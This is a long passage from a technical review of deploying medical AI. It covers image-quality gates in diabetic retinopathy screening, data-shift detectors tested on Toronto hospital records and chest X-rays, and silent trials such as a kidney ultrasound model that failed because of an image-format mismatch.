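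The share of patients affected by rejections can be higher than the share of images rejected. If each patient has one photograph per eye and the system rejects 20% of photographs independently, 36% of patients have at least one rejection. If both photographs of a patient usually fail together, the figure is closer to 20%.

During the study, the team changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of having the system refer those patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The gate's threshold could stay the same because a person now decided whether the patient needed to travel. The reviews used some of the specialist time that the model was supposed to save.

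The model was accurate in the later prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who read the same images, and specificity was about 95% for both. The model and clinics together referred 2,412 patients (31.5%). That total combines retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so we can't tell from it how many people had to travel only because of a bad photograph. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, puts the share of rejected images in this study at 8% to 39%.

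Poor images also caused problems in India, where the Google tool often gave no diagnosis for pictures from field clinics, according to HealthExec, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. But rejection rates can be low. In *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022), trained nurses in a Spanish hospital programme took 7,454 photographs without dilating the patients' pupils, and staff judged only 259 (3.5%) too poor to use. Review of Optometry's *Study Shows Potential of AI-Powered Diabetic Eye Screenings* reports a rate of 5.8% for a handheld camera with dilated pupils.

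Human readers also disagree about which images are readable. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening* reports that, in two Kenyan hospitals, three grades of reader rejected 11%, 19% and 17% of images. A rejection rate of a fifth is therefore within the human range, though a human reader can ask for the patient's records or make an exception.

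### Which patients a gate excludes

Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with few resources can produce. The resulting objection to gates is that clinics with old cameras, bright rooms and hurried staff will have the most images rejected, and their patients may also have to travel farthest to see a specialist.

Screening can miss much of the serious disease at a clinic if nobody examines the rejected patients. If the review's 8% and 39% are treated as the shares of patients lost at two clinics, and the model finds 91.4% of serious disease in the rest, screening finds 84% of all serious disease at the first clinic and 56% at the second. This assumes that disease is equally common among rejected patients, which is probably too optimistic. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites evidence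 that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease of some kind.

Published accuracy figures usually leave out patients rejected at the quality gate. The Spanish study tested its model only on gradable images, and *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), which used a handheld camera, also excluded ungradable ones. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph. A hospital should ask for a second sensitivity figure whose denominator includes every patient with the disease, even those rejected at the gate.

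A confident wrong answer may be worse than none. A patient who hears "no retinopathy" after a blurred photograph has no reason to see a specialist and may go untreated until the next screening or longer. Rejecting the photograph is inconvenient, but the patient and the nurse then know that nobody has ruled out disease.

Both arguments depend on what happens after the rejection. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have poor photographs, and 200 of them have retinopathy. The model has 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity on these images. If patients are told they may have retinopathy, 80% go to the specialist, but only 40% go if they are told the picture was unclear.

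| Policy for poor images | Patients told to see a specialist | Patients who go | Diseased patients whom the specialist sees | Diseased patients told they are clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model's result | 280 | 224 | 96 | 80 |
| Hold every image | 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 0 |
| Report positive results, hold the rest | 1,000 | 512 | 128 | 0 |

Holding every poor image finds slightly less disease than trusting its result, because many patients don't make the journey. If 60% of them went instead of 40%, holding would find more, 120 cases against 96. The mixed policy finds more than either at both attendance rates, because blur is more likely to hide disease than to imitate it. A positive result on a poor photograph is therefore still useful, while a negative one is not.

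Human graders already use a similar rule. In *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a photograph with visible disease that needed referral always counted as adequate, however poor it was. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* describes the same practice, with an eye examination for everyone else whose images were ungradable. An automatic quality check can't follow this rule if it discards the photograph before the model runs, so the software has to run the model on every image and apply the gate to the result. The exception is less suitable when the error can easily create a false positive, as with a blood test in the wrong unit.

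The mixed policy needs the most specialist appointments, which Thailand lacks. Remote review of the images that remain on hold, as in the amended Thai protocol, would reduce the number of journeys. The simplest improvement is probably to check image quality at the camera. If the software shows within seconds that a picture is too dark, the nurse can lower the blinds and retake it while the patient is still in the chair. A limit of perhaps two retakes would prevent the repeated attempts that frustrated the Thai nurses.

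Evidence that gates improve patients' health is missing. Beede and colleagues studied how nurses worked with the system, and Raumviboonsuk and colleagues measured its accuracy, but neither study compared patients at clinics with and without a gate. In their comment *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, published with the later Thai study, Yuan and Lee (2022) list more objective decisions about ungradable images among the benefits that are "implied but unproven". They also warn that patients referred by screening may not be able to get specialist care.

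Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial of AI eye screening as a whole, in which every young person with diabetes who was offered screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. Because the trial compared immediate screening with referral, it doesn't show how much the gate contributed and how much was due to the convenience of an immediate test. A trial of gates could randomly assign clinics to different rules for poor images and count how many patients with serious disease reach a specialist within three months. It would need to follow up all patients equally carefully, including those whose images the software rejected.

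## Experiments with shift detectors that need no diagnoses

Every patient can pass a data-quality gate even when the patients as a group differ from those in the development data. Comparing the model's predictions with the patients' outcomes would show whether the difference matters, but outcomes arrive late. A hospital has to wait two weeks to check a prediction of death within two weeks, and a cancer missed on a mammogram may not be found for a year or more.

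Rare outcomes add to the delay. Suppose a mortality model's sensitivity drops from 84% to 74%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 95 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 1,000 patients arrive each month and 5% die, recording 95 deaths takes almost two months. But the model's inputs and scores are available the same day. If the hypothetical scanner from the theory section added 0.8 to every score, a test on the average score would usually detect the change within 15 patients.

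Diagnoses can also be expensive or unreliable. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, point out that a hospital may have to pay people to label cases, and that a shift can also affect the software that extracts labels from written reports.

### From a batch of patients to an alarm

A shift detector compares a window of recent cases with a reference set from the site and period in which the model was validated. The comparison has three steps.

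1. Compress each case. An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so the detector replaces it with a short list of numbers. These can be the model's own outputs, an approach called black box shift detection, or an embedding from a separate network.
2. Compare the two sets. For a single output, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Longer lists need a test that handles many numbers together.
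3. Set an alarm level. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. An alarm at p < 0.05 therefore means a false alarm in about one test in 20.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell recent cases from reference cases. If it does better than chance, the two sets differ. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as impractical for continuous monitoring because each new window of cases needs a new classifier.

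### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most of the experiments below use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on the similarity between pairs of cases. For two compressed cases a and b, the usual measure of similarity is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them and σ sets the scale, often from the median distance between all cases. The similarity is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. With m reference cases z and n recent cases z′, the estimate is

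MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

The first two sums leave out each case's comparison with itself. MMD² is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the recent set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. If all three averages are 0.6, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2, or zero. If the average between the sets is 0.5 and the other two are still 0.6, MMD² is 0.2.

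MMD can detect changes in the spread or shape of the data as well as in the average. If a new monitor gave noisier readings with the same average, MMD would rise, but a comparison of averages would not show the change.

To get a p-value, the detector pools the cases, shuffles them into two random sets of the original sizes and recalculates MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, p is about 0.01. An MMD² of 0.2 has no clinical meaning in itself and can't be converted into a number of missed diagnoses, because it depends on σ and on how the detector compresses the cases.

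### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such a detector on hospital records. The researchers used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven hospitals in and around Toronto between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a neural network for sequences, predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. It had 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports. The researchers filled gaps with the patient's previous value or, if there was none, with the next one. A live system could use the next value only if it was already on record.

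The team chose its detector by adding random noise to the data or swapping features, then checking which combination of compression method and statistical test best detected the change. The best combination used the model's outputs as the compressed data and MMD as the test. For each scenario, the team trained a model on source data, such as one type of hospital, and ran the detector on target data, such as the other type. To track changes over time, it used 14-day windows, roughly the average length of stay.

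| Change | Alarm? |
|---|---|
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | Yes |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly for younger groups |
| Patients of one sex | No |
| High-sensitivity troponin test introduced at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes |
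| Change in the number of D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 pandemic, all patients together | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

BNP is a hormone that a strained heart releases, and D-dimer is a fragment of dissolved blood clots. The two changes happened around 2015 and 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. A change in how often staff order a test is a missingness shift, and the troponin upgrade was an acquisition shift. The detector raised an alarm for the missingness shifts but not for the acquisition shift.

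It is surprising that the troponin upgrade raised no alarm, because the new test changes what a detectable level means. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites work on the difficulty clinicians had in adapting to it. The model has 91 inputs, so a change in one blood test may hardly have moved its outputs, in which case the upgrade probably did little harm. But errors in opposite directions could also have left the outputs looking the same overall, so the lack of an alarm is not evidence that the model stayed accurate for heart patients.

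The detector flagged a shift between hospital types in only one direction. MMD between two sets is the same in either direction, so the asymmetry must come mainly from the compression, which used outputs from a model trained at academic hospitals in one comparison and from a model trained at community hospitals in the other. Whether the detector flags a shift therefore depends on the model as well as on the patients. Subasri and colleagues suggest that community hospitals' larger share of nursing-home patients may contribute. The academic group also had five hospitals and more than twice as many hospital stays, so its model was trained on more varied data.

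Alarms in Toronto tended to coincide with worse predictions. After the BNP and D-dimer changes, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It also fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. When the model moved from community to academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older but rose by 0.07 for younger ones.

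For the younger patients, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, fell by 0.26 while AUROC rose. The precision-recall area falls when deaths are rarer, even if the model ranks patients equally well. The margins of error for all these figures come from training the model five times with different random starting weights, so they leave out the uncertainty due to small numbers of patients, which could be large for one diagnosis at one hospital.

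### Transfer and updating in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues also compared ways of preparing a model for a particular hospital. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 on average, at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals did slightly better with a model trained only on community data, which gained 0.05. Adding more community data made the model steadily worse for academic hospitals.

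Fine-tuning only the last layer of a trained network with data from the target hospital improved results at six of the seven hospitals when the starting model came from the same type of hospital. The exception was hospital 2, where the best model was trained without data from hospital 3. These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in the category the model predicted worst, mainly people receiving palliative care.

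The team then used past data to simulate 18 months of use, from March 2019 to August 2020, and compared a locked model with models updated at fixed intervals or after an alarm. Updating after an alarm worked better than updating on a schedule. The best alarm level was p < 0.01, with 1,000 hospital stays in each test. Unlike the detector, the updates needed outcomes, and they used data from the previous 60 days to allow for late ones. Longer training led to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned from older data.

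The size of the benefit is uncertain. Subasri and colleagues report that alarm-triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic, but they also report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.87 for different groups of diagnoses. Even if the updated model had reached 0.87, the locked one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The 0.44 may be a misprint, and relying on it would be unwise. They also appear to have tuned the updating method on the same 18 months used to measure the gain, which would make any gain look larger than a hospital should expect.

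### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tested detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, the Ontario health system from the coverage section. One detector used a network's outputs for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Another used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code (here 512 numbers) and rebuild the image from it. A third combined the two, and all three used MMD.

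To test for shift during the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed steady through the first wave. The combined detector raised a somewhat delayed alarm when COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended.

Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for a change in the data. But a hospital mostly wants to know whether a change in the data reliably indicates a loss of accuracy, and here it did not. The steady AUROC also does not prove that the network was safe for the new patients, because COVID-19 was not one of its 14 findings and missing it could not count as an error.

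The researchers also created artificial shifts by replacing part of the recent set with one kind of patient, using 4,000 images in each set. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18–35 raised an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. This is partly because young adults were rarer. They made up 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the images nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. People over 65 already made up 62%, and replacing 30% raised their share only to 73%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors were more sensitive to extra inpatients, who made up 57% of patients, than to extra outpatients, who made up 19%. Kore and colleagues worry that detectors may protect some groups of patients better than others.

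Sample size had a large effect. With 500 images in each set, no increase in the share of men brought the p-value below 0.1. With 4,000, the p-value dropped below 0.05 when men's images replaced 40% of the recent set. A small hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000. The detector raised an alarm during the pandemic with only 500 images because the pandemic changed the X-rays much more than a different balance of men and women would.

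The study cannot show how these detectors respond to a new machine, because the researchers standardised the data by keeping only images from the ten most used machines. Those machines had taken about 98% of all the images.

### Outputs for prevalence, image features for scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues tested that kind of change on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created prevalence shifts by changing the share of patients with each diagnosis, and acquisition shifts by changing the share of images from each scanner or site. They repeated each experiment 200 times with different random samples and counted how often the detector raised an alarm.

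Outputs worked best for prevalence shift, which makes sense because a model that detects a disease gives more high scores when more patients have it. Embeddings worked best for acquisition shift. With 250 mammography exams, the detector that used outputs found only 25% of the changes in device mix, while nearly every detector that used embeddings found at least 80%. When the share of women among chest X-ray patients changed, the detector that used outputs raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, no more often than expected by chance.

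The best embeddings came from self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images, for example by matching two altered copies of the same picture. The diagnostic network is a poor choice because its training tends to remove information that doesn't help with the diagnosis, which can include traces of the scanner. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs did at least as well as those trained on medical images, so a hospital could download one instead of training its own.

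A combined detector runs one test on each model output and one on the embeddings. To limit false alarms from the extra tests, it divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests (Bonferroni correction). A model with two outputs requires three tests, so the threshold for each falls from 0.05 to 0.017. The 2025 conference version of the study, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, gives results for 1,000 chest X-rays from Spain. The embedding test alone detected 65% of prevalence shifts and all shifts in scanner or sex. The combined detector found close to 100% of all three types.

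These experiments changed the mix of scanners that were already in the data. A model trained on images from both scanners may handle them equally well, so its outputs should stay the same when the mix changes. If so, the output detector correctly raised no alarm, provided the aim is to find harm. A scanner that was not in the training data can have a much larger effect on outputs, as scanner B did in the breast-screening study.

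### Telling one kind of shift from another

The right remedy depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a standard recalibration method for prevalence shift on a pneumonia model. The method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and adjusts every probability to match. It restored calibration when they raised the share of patients with pneumonia from 3% to 20%, but made calibration much worse when they instead raised the share of images from Philips scanners from 40% to 90%.

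If prevalence really rises from 3% to 20%, an estimate of 10% for a patient should rise to 47%. If the software infers the same rise from a scanner that merely inflates scores, it will raise estimates that were already too high. Conversely, the alignment method for new scanners causes errors when the real change is in prevalence.

To identify the cause, Roschewitz and colleagues use the fact that outputs and embeddings respond to different shifts. After the combined detector has raised an alarm, their procedure has four steps:

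1. Estimate the share of recent patients with the disease from the model's outputs.
2. Resample the reference set, whose diagnoses are known, until it has the same share.
3. Compare the embeddings of this adjusted reference set with those of the recent images.
4. If they still differ, compare the outputs too.

| Embeddings after adjustment | Outputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | No need to check | Prevalence shift only |
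| Still different | Different before adjustment but not after | Prevalence shift and a change in the images |
| Still different | Any other result | A change in the images only |

In the conference version, the procedure correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of changes in the images, using 500 images or 250 mammography exams. For mixtures of the two, accuracy was 75%. The procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a change in the patients' sex or age, since both alter the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding information from records, such as the scanner model.

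Two of the steps can go wrong. Estimating prevalence from outputs assumes that the model's scores are distributed as before within the diseased and healthy groups, which a new scanner can change. In the theory section's example, the average score reaches 1.0 either because the scanner adds 0.8 or because half the patients are ill. If the scanner is the cause, the procedure might estimate a prevalence far above the true 10%, resample the reference set to match, and report a mixture of prevalence shift and image shift when only the images have changed. The procedure also treats the lack of a significant difference as proof that the images are unchanged (first row of the table). With a small sample, a real change in the images can easily go undetected and be reported as prevalence shift alone.

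### Alarm rates over time

False alarms add up in a shift detector as they do in a data-quality gate. Over the roughly 550 days of the Toronto simulation, a daily test on unchanged data would give false alarms on about 27 days at p < 0.05, and on five or six at p < 0.01. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, so a single low value on their timeline is weak evidence, although an alarm at the start of a pandemic is unlikely to be chance.

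Overlapping windows make false alarms come in runs. Two 14-day windows that start a day apart share 13 days of patients, so an unusual group can keep the alarm on for a week or more. If each alarm automatically updates the model, as in Toronto, a false alarm can trigger an update that makes a good model worse.

A stricter alarm level reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more small changes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests below 5%, Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.00014 for each alarm. A test based on 1,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value that low, because p is about 0.001 even if no shuffle matches the real result. It would need at least 7,300 shuffles. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods designed for a continuing stream of tests, which control the share of alarms that are false and do not need a fixed end date.

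The shuffling must also keep related data together. A mammography exam has four similar images, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole exams, because treating the images as independent would cause too many false alarms. Daily predictions for the same hospital patient create a similar problem.

The choice of reference set also affects how long alarms last and whether slow changes trigger them. With a fixed reference, a permanent but harmless change, such as the opening of a maternity ward, keeps the alarm on until someone replaces the reference set. With a moving reference, like the one Kore and colleagues used, the alarm stops by itself once both windows contain the new kind of data. But a moving reference can miss a slow change. If a scanner's lamp fades and scores fall by 0.02 a month, neighbouring months look almost the same, even though scores fall by 0.72 over three years. A hospital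 could run both comparisons, with a stricter alarm level to allow for the extra tests.

### Whether an alarm predicts harm

Unlabelled data can't show whether a particular change is harmful, for the reason given in the theory section. Alarms could still be useful if harmful changes caused most of them, but the experiments disagree about that. In Toronto, alarms accompanied losses in accuracy, whereas in the Ontario X-rays the detector raised an alarm while average accuracy held steady. Roschewitz and colleagues measured how often detectors found a shift, but not how often the shift hurt patients.

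A p-value is a poor guide to harm because it depends heavily on sample size. Suppose a scanner adds 0.05 to every score in the invented model. Sensitivity and specificity change by only about one percentage point, but with 3,400 patients a test on the average score would usually raise an alarm. A small clinic can have a serious problem but too few patients to trigger one. It makes sense to report the size of the change next to the p-value, preferably in units that clinicians understand, such as the share of patients above the model's threshold.

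Whether a shift counts as harmless also depends on whether performance is averaged across findings or measured for each one. When Kore and colleagues varied the mix of patients from two hospital sites, performance measures averaged over all 14 findings changed by less than 3%, but those for individual findings changed more. An alarm that seems false based on average performance may therefore be correct for patients with a particular disease.

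Detectors can also show when a hospital's sample of checked cases has gone out of date, a use that doesn't depend on predicting harm. Kore and colleagues give an example along these lines. Suppose a model is wrong for 7% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. The expected error rate is 8.3%. If the patients become 90% women and the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, the reported rate stays at 8.3% while the true rate is 18.7%. A shift detector, or simply a count of men and women, would show that the sample needs to change.

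Dolin and colleagues would base the decision on the performance test described in the theory section, which allows for a set tolerance. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. They also propose two other tests. One checks whether performance is above a fixed minimum. The other looks for changes in which patients the model gets wrong, so it can detect a problem in one group even if overall accuracy is unchanged. Their position paper doesn't report a hospital trial of the whole scheme.

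Testing whether a model's sensitivity has fallen by more than a set tolerance can require many confirmed diagnoses. If the known sensitivity is 84% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 110 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 69%. With 20, it would miss the fall about three times in four.

This exposes a weakness in how Dolin and colleagues set up the test, which assumes that performance is still within tolerance unless there is strong evidence against it. They say the approach is useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but almost any model will pass when there are few diagnoses. A hospital that wants to demonstrate this should reverse the test and assume that the loss exceeds the tolerance until the data rule that out. The reversed test needs many more cases if the true loss is close to the tolerance, but a shortage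 of data then makes a model less likely to pass.

A hospital that checks diagnoses only after its detector raises an alarm will miss concept shifts, such as a new definition of the disease. If the hospital also labelled a small random sample of cases each month, it would cover these shifts, and an alarm could prompt it to label more. Dolin and colleagues also suggest choosing the cases whose labels would be most informative, such as those about which the model is least certain. This can find a problem with fewer labels, but the model's error rate is higher among such cases than among patients generally, so the hospital would have to correct for the selection before reporting an overall error rate.

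None of these studies followed a long series of real changes and counted how many alarms coincided with a loss of accuracy and how many losses raised no alarm. Researchers could do this with past data if a group of hospitals had kept dated records of new scanners, laboratory tests and software updates. Past data would already include the outcomes that arrive too late for daily monitoring.

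## Silent trials: testing changed preprocessing before retraining

A shift detector can show that a hospital's data have changed, but the hospital must still decide whether to repair the data, move the threshold or retrain the model. A silent trial can provide evidence for that decision without affecting care. The kidney ultrasound trial in Toronto, which provided the machine counts in the coverage section, shows why it is useful to check the data for faults first.

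### A kidney model that flagged every child

From August to December 2020, clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children treated infants with swollen kidneys as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the ultrasound images from each visit. The researchers later looked up which children needed surgery. Kwong and colleagues had chosen a threshold meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because their clinicians considered a missed obstruction especially harmful.

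| Model and data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of the body added as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with every age set to zero | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| The same, with every side set to zero | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Trial images re-saved as JPEG, images only | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
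| Trial images re-saved as JPEG, with age and side | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained model, second silent trial, images only | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Retrained model, second silent trial, with age and side | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first trial, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, although only 136 had an obstruction. Its AUROC had a reported confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.50. With this many kidneys, even random scores would give an interval of about 0.44 to 0.56, so the model had probably given nearly every image the same score. This suggests a problem with the image files, because younger patients or milder disease can make a model less accurate but would be unlikely to make all its scores equal.

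The team first considered the patients as well as the images. Children in the trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61 in the original data. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, 57 of 136 (42%) compared with 68 of 187 (36%). The paper gives p < 0.01 for the difference in side, but with those counts a difference that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. The team refitted the model to the original data with age and kidney side as extra inputs, but this raised AUROC only to 0.51.

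The team then looked at the files and found that the original images were JPEGs, while the trial's were PNGs, some processed and some not. Applying the same preprocessing to the PNGs had not helped. When the team also saved each processed image as a JPEG and read it back in, AUROC rose to 0.84 without any training on the new cases.

Kwong and colleagues don't say which property of the file mattered. JPEG compression discards fine detail, but saving an image as a JPEG also normally limits each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels. Some common software reads PNG pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and JPEG pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. A scale mismatch would explain near-identical scores better than a slight difference in detail would. If that was the cause, a range check on pixel values could have caught the mismatch on the first image.

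### What the repair left undone

Re-saving the images restored most of the model's ranking performance but not its operating point. With a specificity of 26%, the image-only model would still have flagged about 421 of the 523 kidneys, including 286 without an obstruction. At the original specificity of 69%, it would have flagged only about 120 unobstructed kidneys.

A higher threshold would probably have recovered part of the loss. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.84 allows about 55% specificity at the intended 90% sensitivity. The same assumption predicts 98% sensitivity at 26% specificity, close to the reported 99%, so it fits these data reasonably well. The paper reports no attempt to move the threshold before retraining.

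The team retrained the model on the original data and the first trial's data, then tested it on 711 kidneys in a second silent trial. AUROC was 0.92 with images alone. It is unclear how much of the rise from 0.84 came from retraining, because the second trial had different patients and the paper doesn't report how the repaired original model performed on them. Running both models on the second trial's images would have shown this with almost no extra work. Sensitivity was again well above the 90% target, so a higher threshold could have reduced false alarms in this trial too.

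Retraining before anyone had found the format problem could have added a new fault. In the first trial, 26% of kidneys had an obstruction, compared with 11% in the original data. A network trained on both sets in their own formats could learn to associate PNG files with obstruction. In the pooled data, file format alone predicts obstruction with an AUROC of 0.61. In the second trial only 11% of kidneys had an obstruction, so a model that had learned this shortcut would have overestimated the risk. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks failed in much the same way.

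### Separating the year from the data route

The Toronto team found its fault by trying one explanation after another. Ötles and colleagues designed their silent trial in Michigan so that they could look for such faults. They extracted the live year's records again from the data warehouse, which let them separate the effect of the changed data route from the effect of time. The change of route lowered AUROC by 0.016, while the passing of a year did not lower it.

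The 0.016 loss in AUROC from the data route was not statistically significant, but the analysis was less sensitive than it could have been. The researchers estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of patients, and they drew these separately for the warehouse and live data, ignoring that both contained the same patients. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.022 for the difference. If the two AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.9, a paired analysis would reduce the standard error to about 0.007, less than half the difference. The true correlation could be lower, so the loss may still be due to chance.

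Comparing individual patients showed a few large disagreements that were not visible in the averages. Scores from the two routes had a correlation of 0.9, but for 46 of the 26,864 hospital stays they differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of those 46, the live route had failed to run on many days of the stay. The largest disagreements were therefore mostly due to missing runs, and correcting the codes would not have removed them.

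To find out which inputs caused the loss, the team replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version and remeasured AUROC. On data from July to December 2020, AUROC was 0.769 with all live inputs. Replacing the patients' medication history raised it to 0.787, current medications to 0.774 and locations in the hospital to 0.772. Replacing vital signs lowered it to 0.766. The largest of 20 such changes is partly due to chance, but medication history is a plausible cause of the loss because the live route had to combine warehouse records with recent ones to cover 90 days.

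For the conflicting location codes, the researchers recommend using the same processing code on both routes. The unstable medication orders were harder to fix. The team replaced them with records of the doses staff actually gave, which change less afterwards. This changes what the input means, so the model needs refitting.

### A parallel run, step by step

A hospital that plans to change its preprocessing can run the old and new versions side by side. When this is done on live data, software engineers call it a shadow deployment, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes as logging a candidate version's outputs on live traffic without serving them. The steps below are a proposal that combines this practice with the methods of the Toronto and Michigan trials, and they are not based on an existing standard.

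1. Freeze the model and its threshold, give the preprocessing its own version number, and write down how much change is acceptable.
2. Replay stored raw cases through the old and new preprocessing.
3. Run both versions on the same live inputs and keep the new version's output hidden.
4. Compare the input fields, then the scores, then the decisions at the threshold.
5. Obtain diagnoses for cases on which the versions disagree and for a random sample of the rest.
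6. Choose between repair, recalibration and retraining.

A new version number for each combination of model and preprocessing can keep automated trial software from skipping slides it scored under the old preprocessing. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run silent trials at three institutions in New York and Munich. It supplies slides to a frozen model that predicts whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. To avoid scoring a slide twice, the software builds a key from the slide's identifier and location and the model's name and version. The key as described leaves out the preprocessing version. If a hospital changed only the preprocessing, the software would skip slides it had already scored, unless the team set up a separate trial or gave the combination a new version number.

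Replaying stored cases is quick and puts no patient at risk. In *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) describe a plan to do this for a model that predicts deterioration in a 42-bed children's intensive-care unit. They would replay old signals through the live system and compare its intermediate results and final output with those of an existing reference program. Checking the intermediate results matters because two errors can cancel out in one batch of patients but not in the next.

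A replay cannot reproduce delays, such as Michigan's late flags for abnormal laboratory results, because the stored records already include data that arrived late. The live run exposes these delays, provided both versions read the record at the same time. If one reads it at 6 a.m. and the other at noon, results that arrive in between will look like an effect of the preprocessing. Saving a copy of the raw input each time is safest, since hospital systems overwrite old values. Ötles and colleagues would like databases that can show what they contained at any past moment.

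The comparison should include every eligible patient, even those who never received a score. Campanella and colleagues list failures before, during and after the model runs: the system may overlook an eligible case, a slide may be unavailable, a job may crash, or a result may arrive too late to use. If the new preprocessing fails on the most difficult 5% of images, comparing only the remaining 95% will make it look better than it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 article, similarly recommends that silent trials record missing data, delays and how often the model is run on patients it does not support.

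Sometimes the old version cannot run on new data, for example when a manufacturer's update replaces the image-processing software overnight. The hospital can save raw data before the update and run them through the new software afterwards. If that is impossible, it can try to convert new files back to the old form, as the Toronto team did.

### Comparing the decisions

Suppose that 2,000 cases go through both versions, and that 90 are flagged only by the old version and 30 only by the new one. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the versions disagree:

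z = (90 − 30) / √(90 + 30) = 60 / 10.95 = 5.5

If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in ten million, so the new preprocessing has clearly reduced the number of flags. The test doesn't show which version is right, since the old one may have raised 90 false alarms or the new one may have missed 90 cancers.

The test also misses changes that balance out. If the old version alone flagged 60 patients and the new version alone flagged another 60, z would be zero, even though 120 patients would get a different decision. The hospital should therefore report the share of changed decisions, here 6%, alongside the test result, and count each patient once, as in a coverage map.

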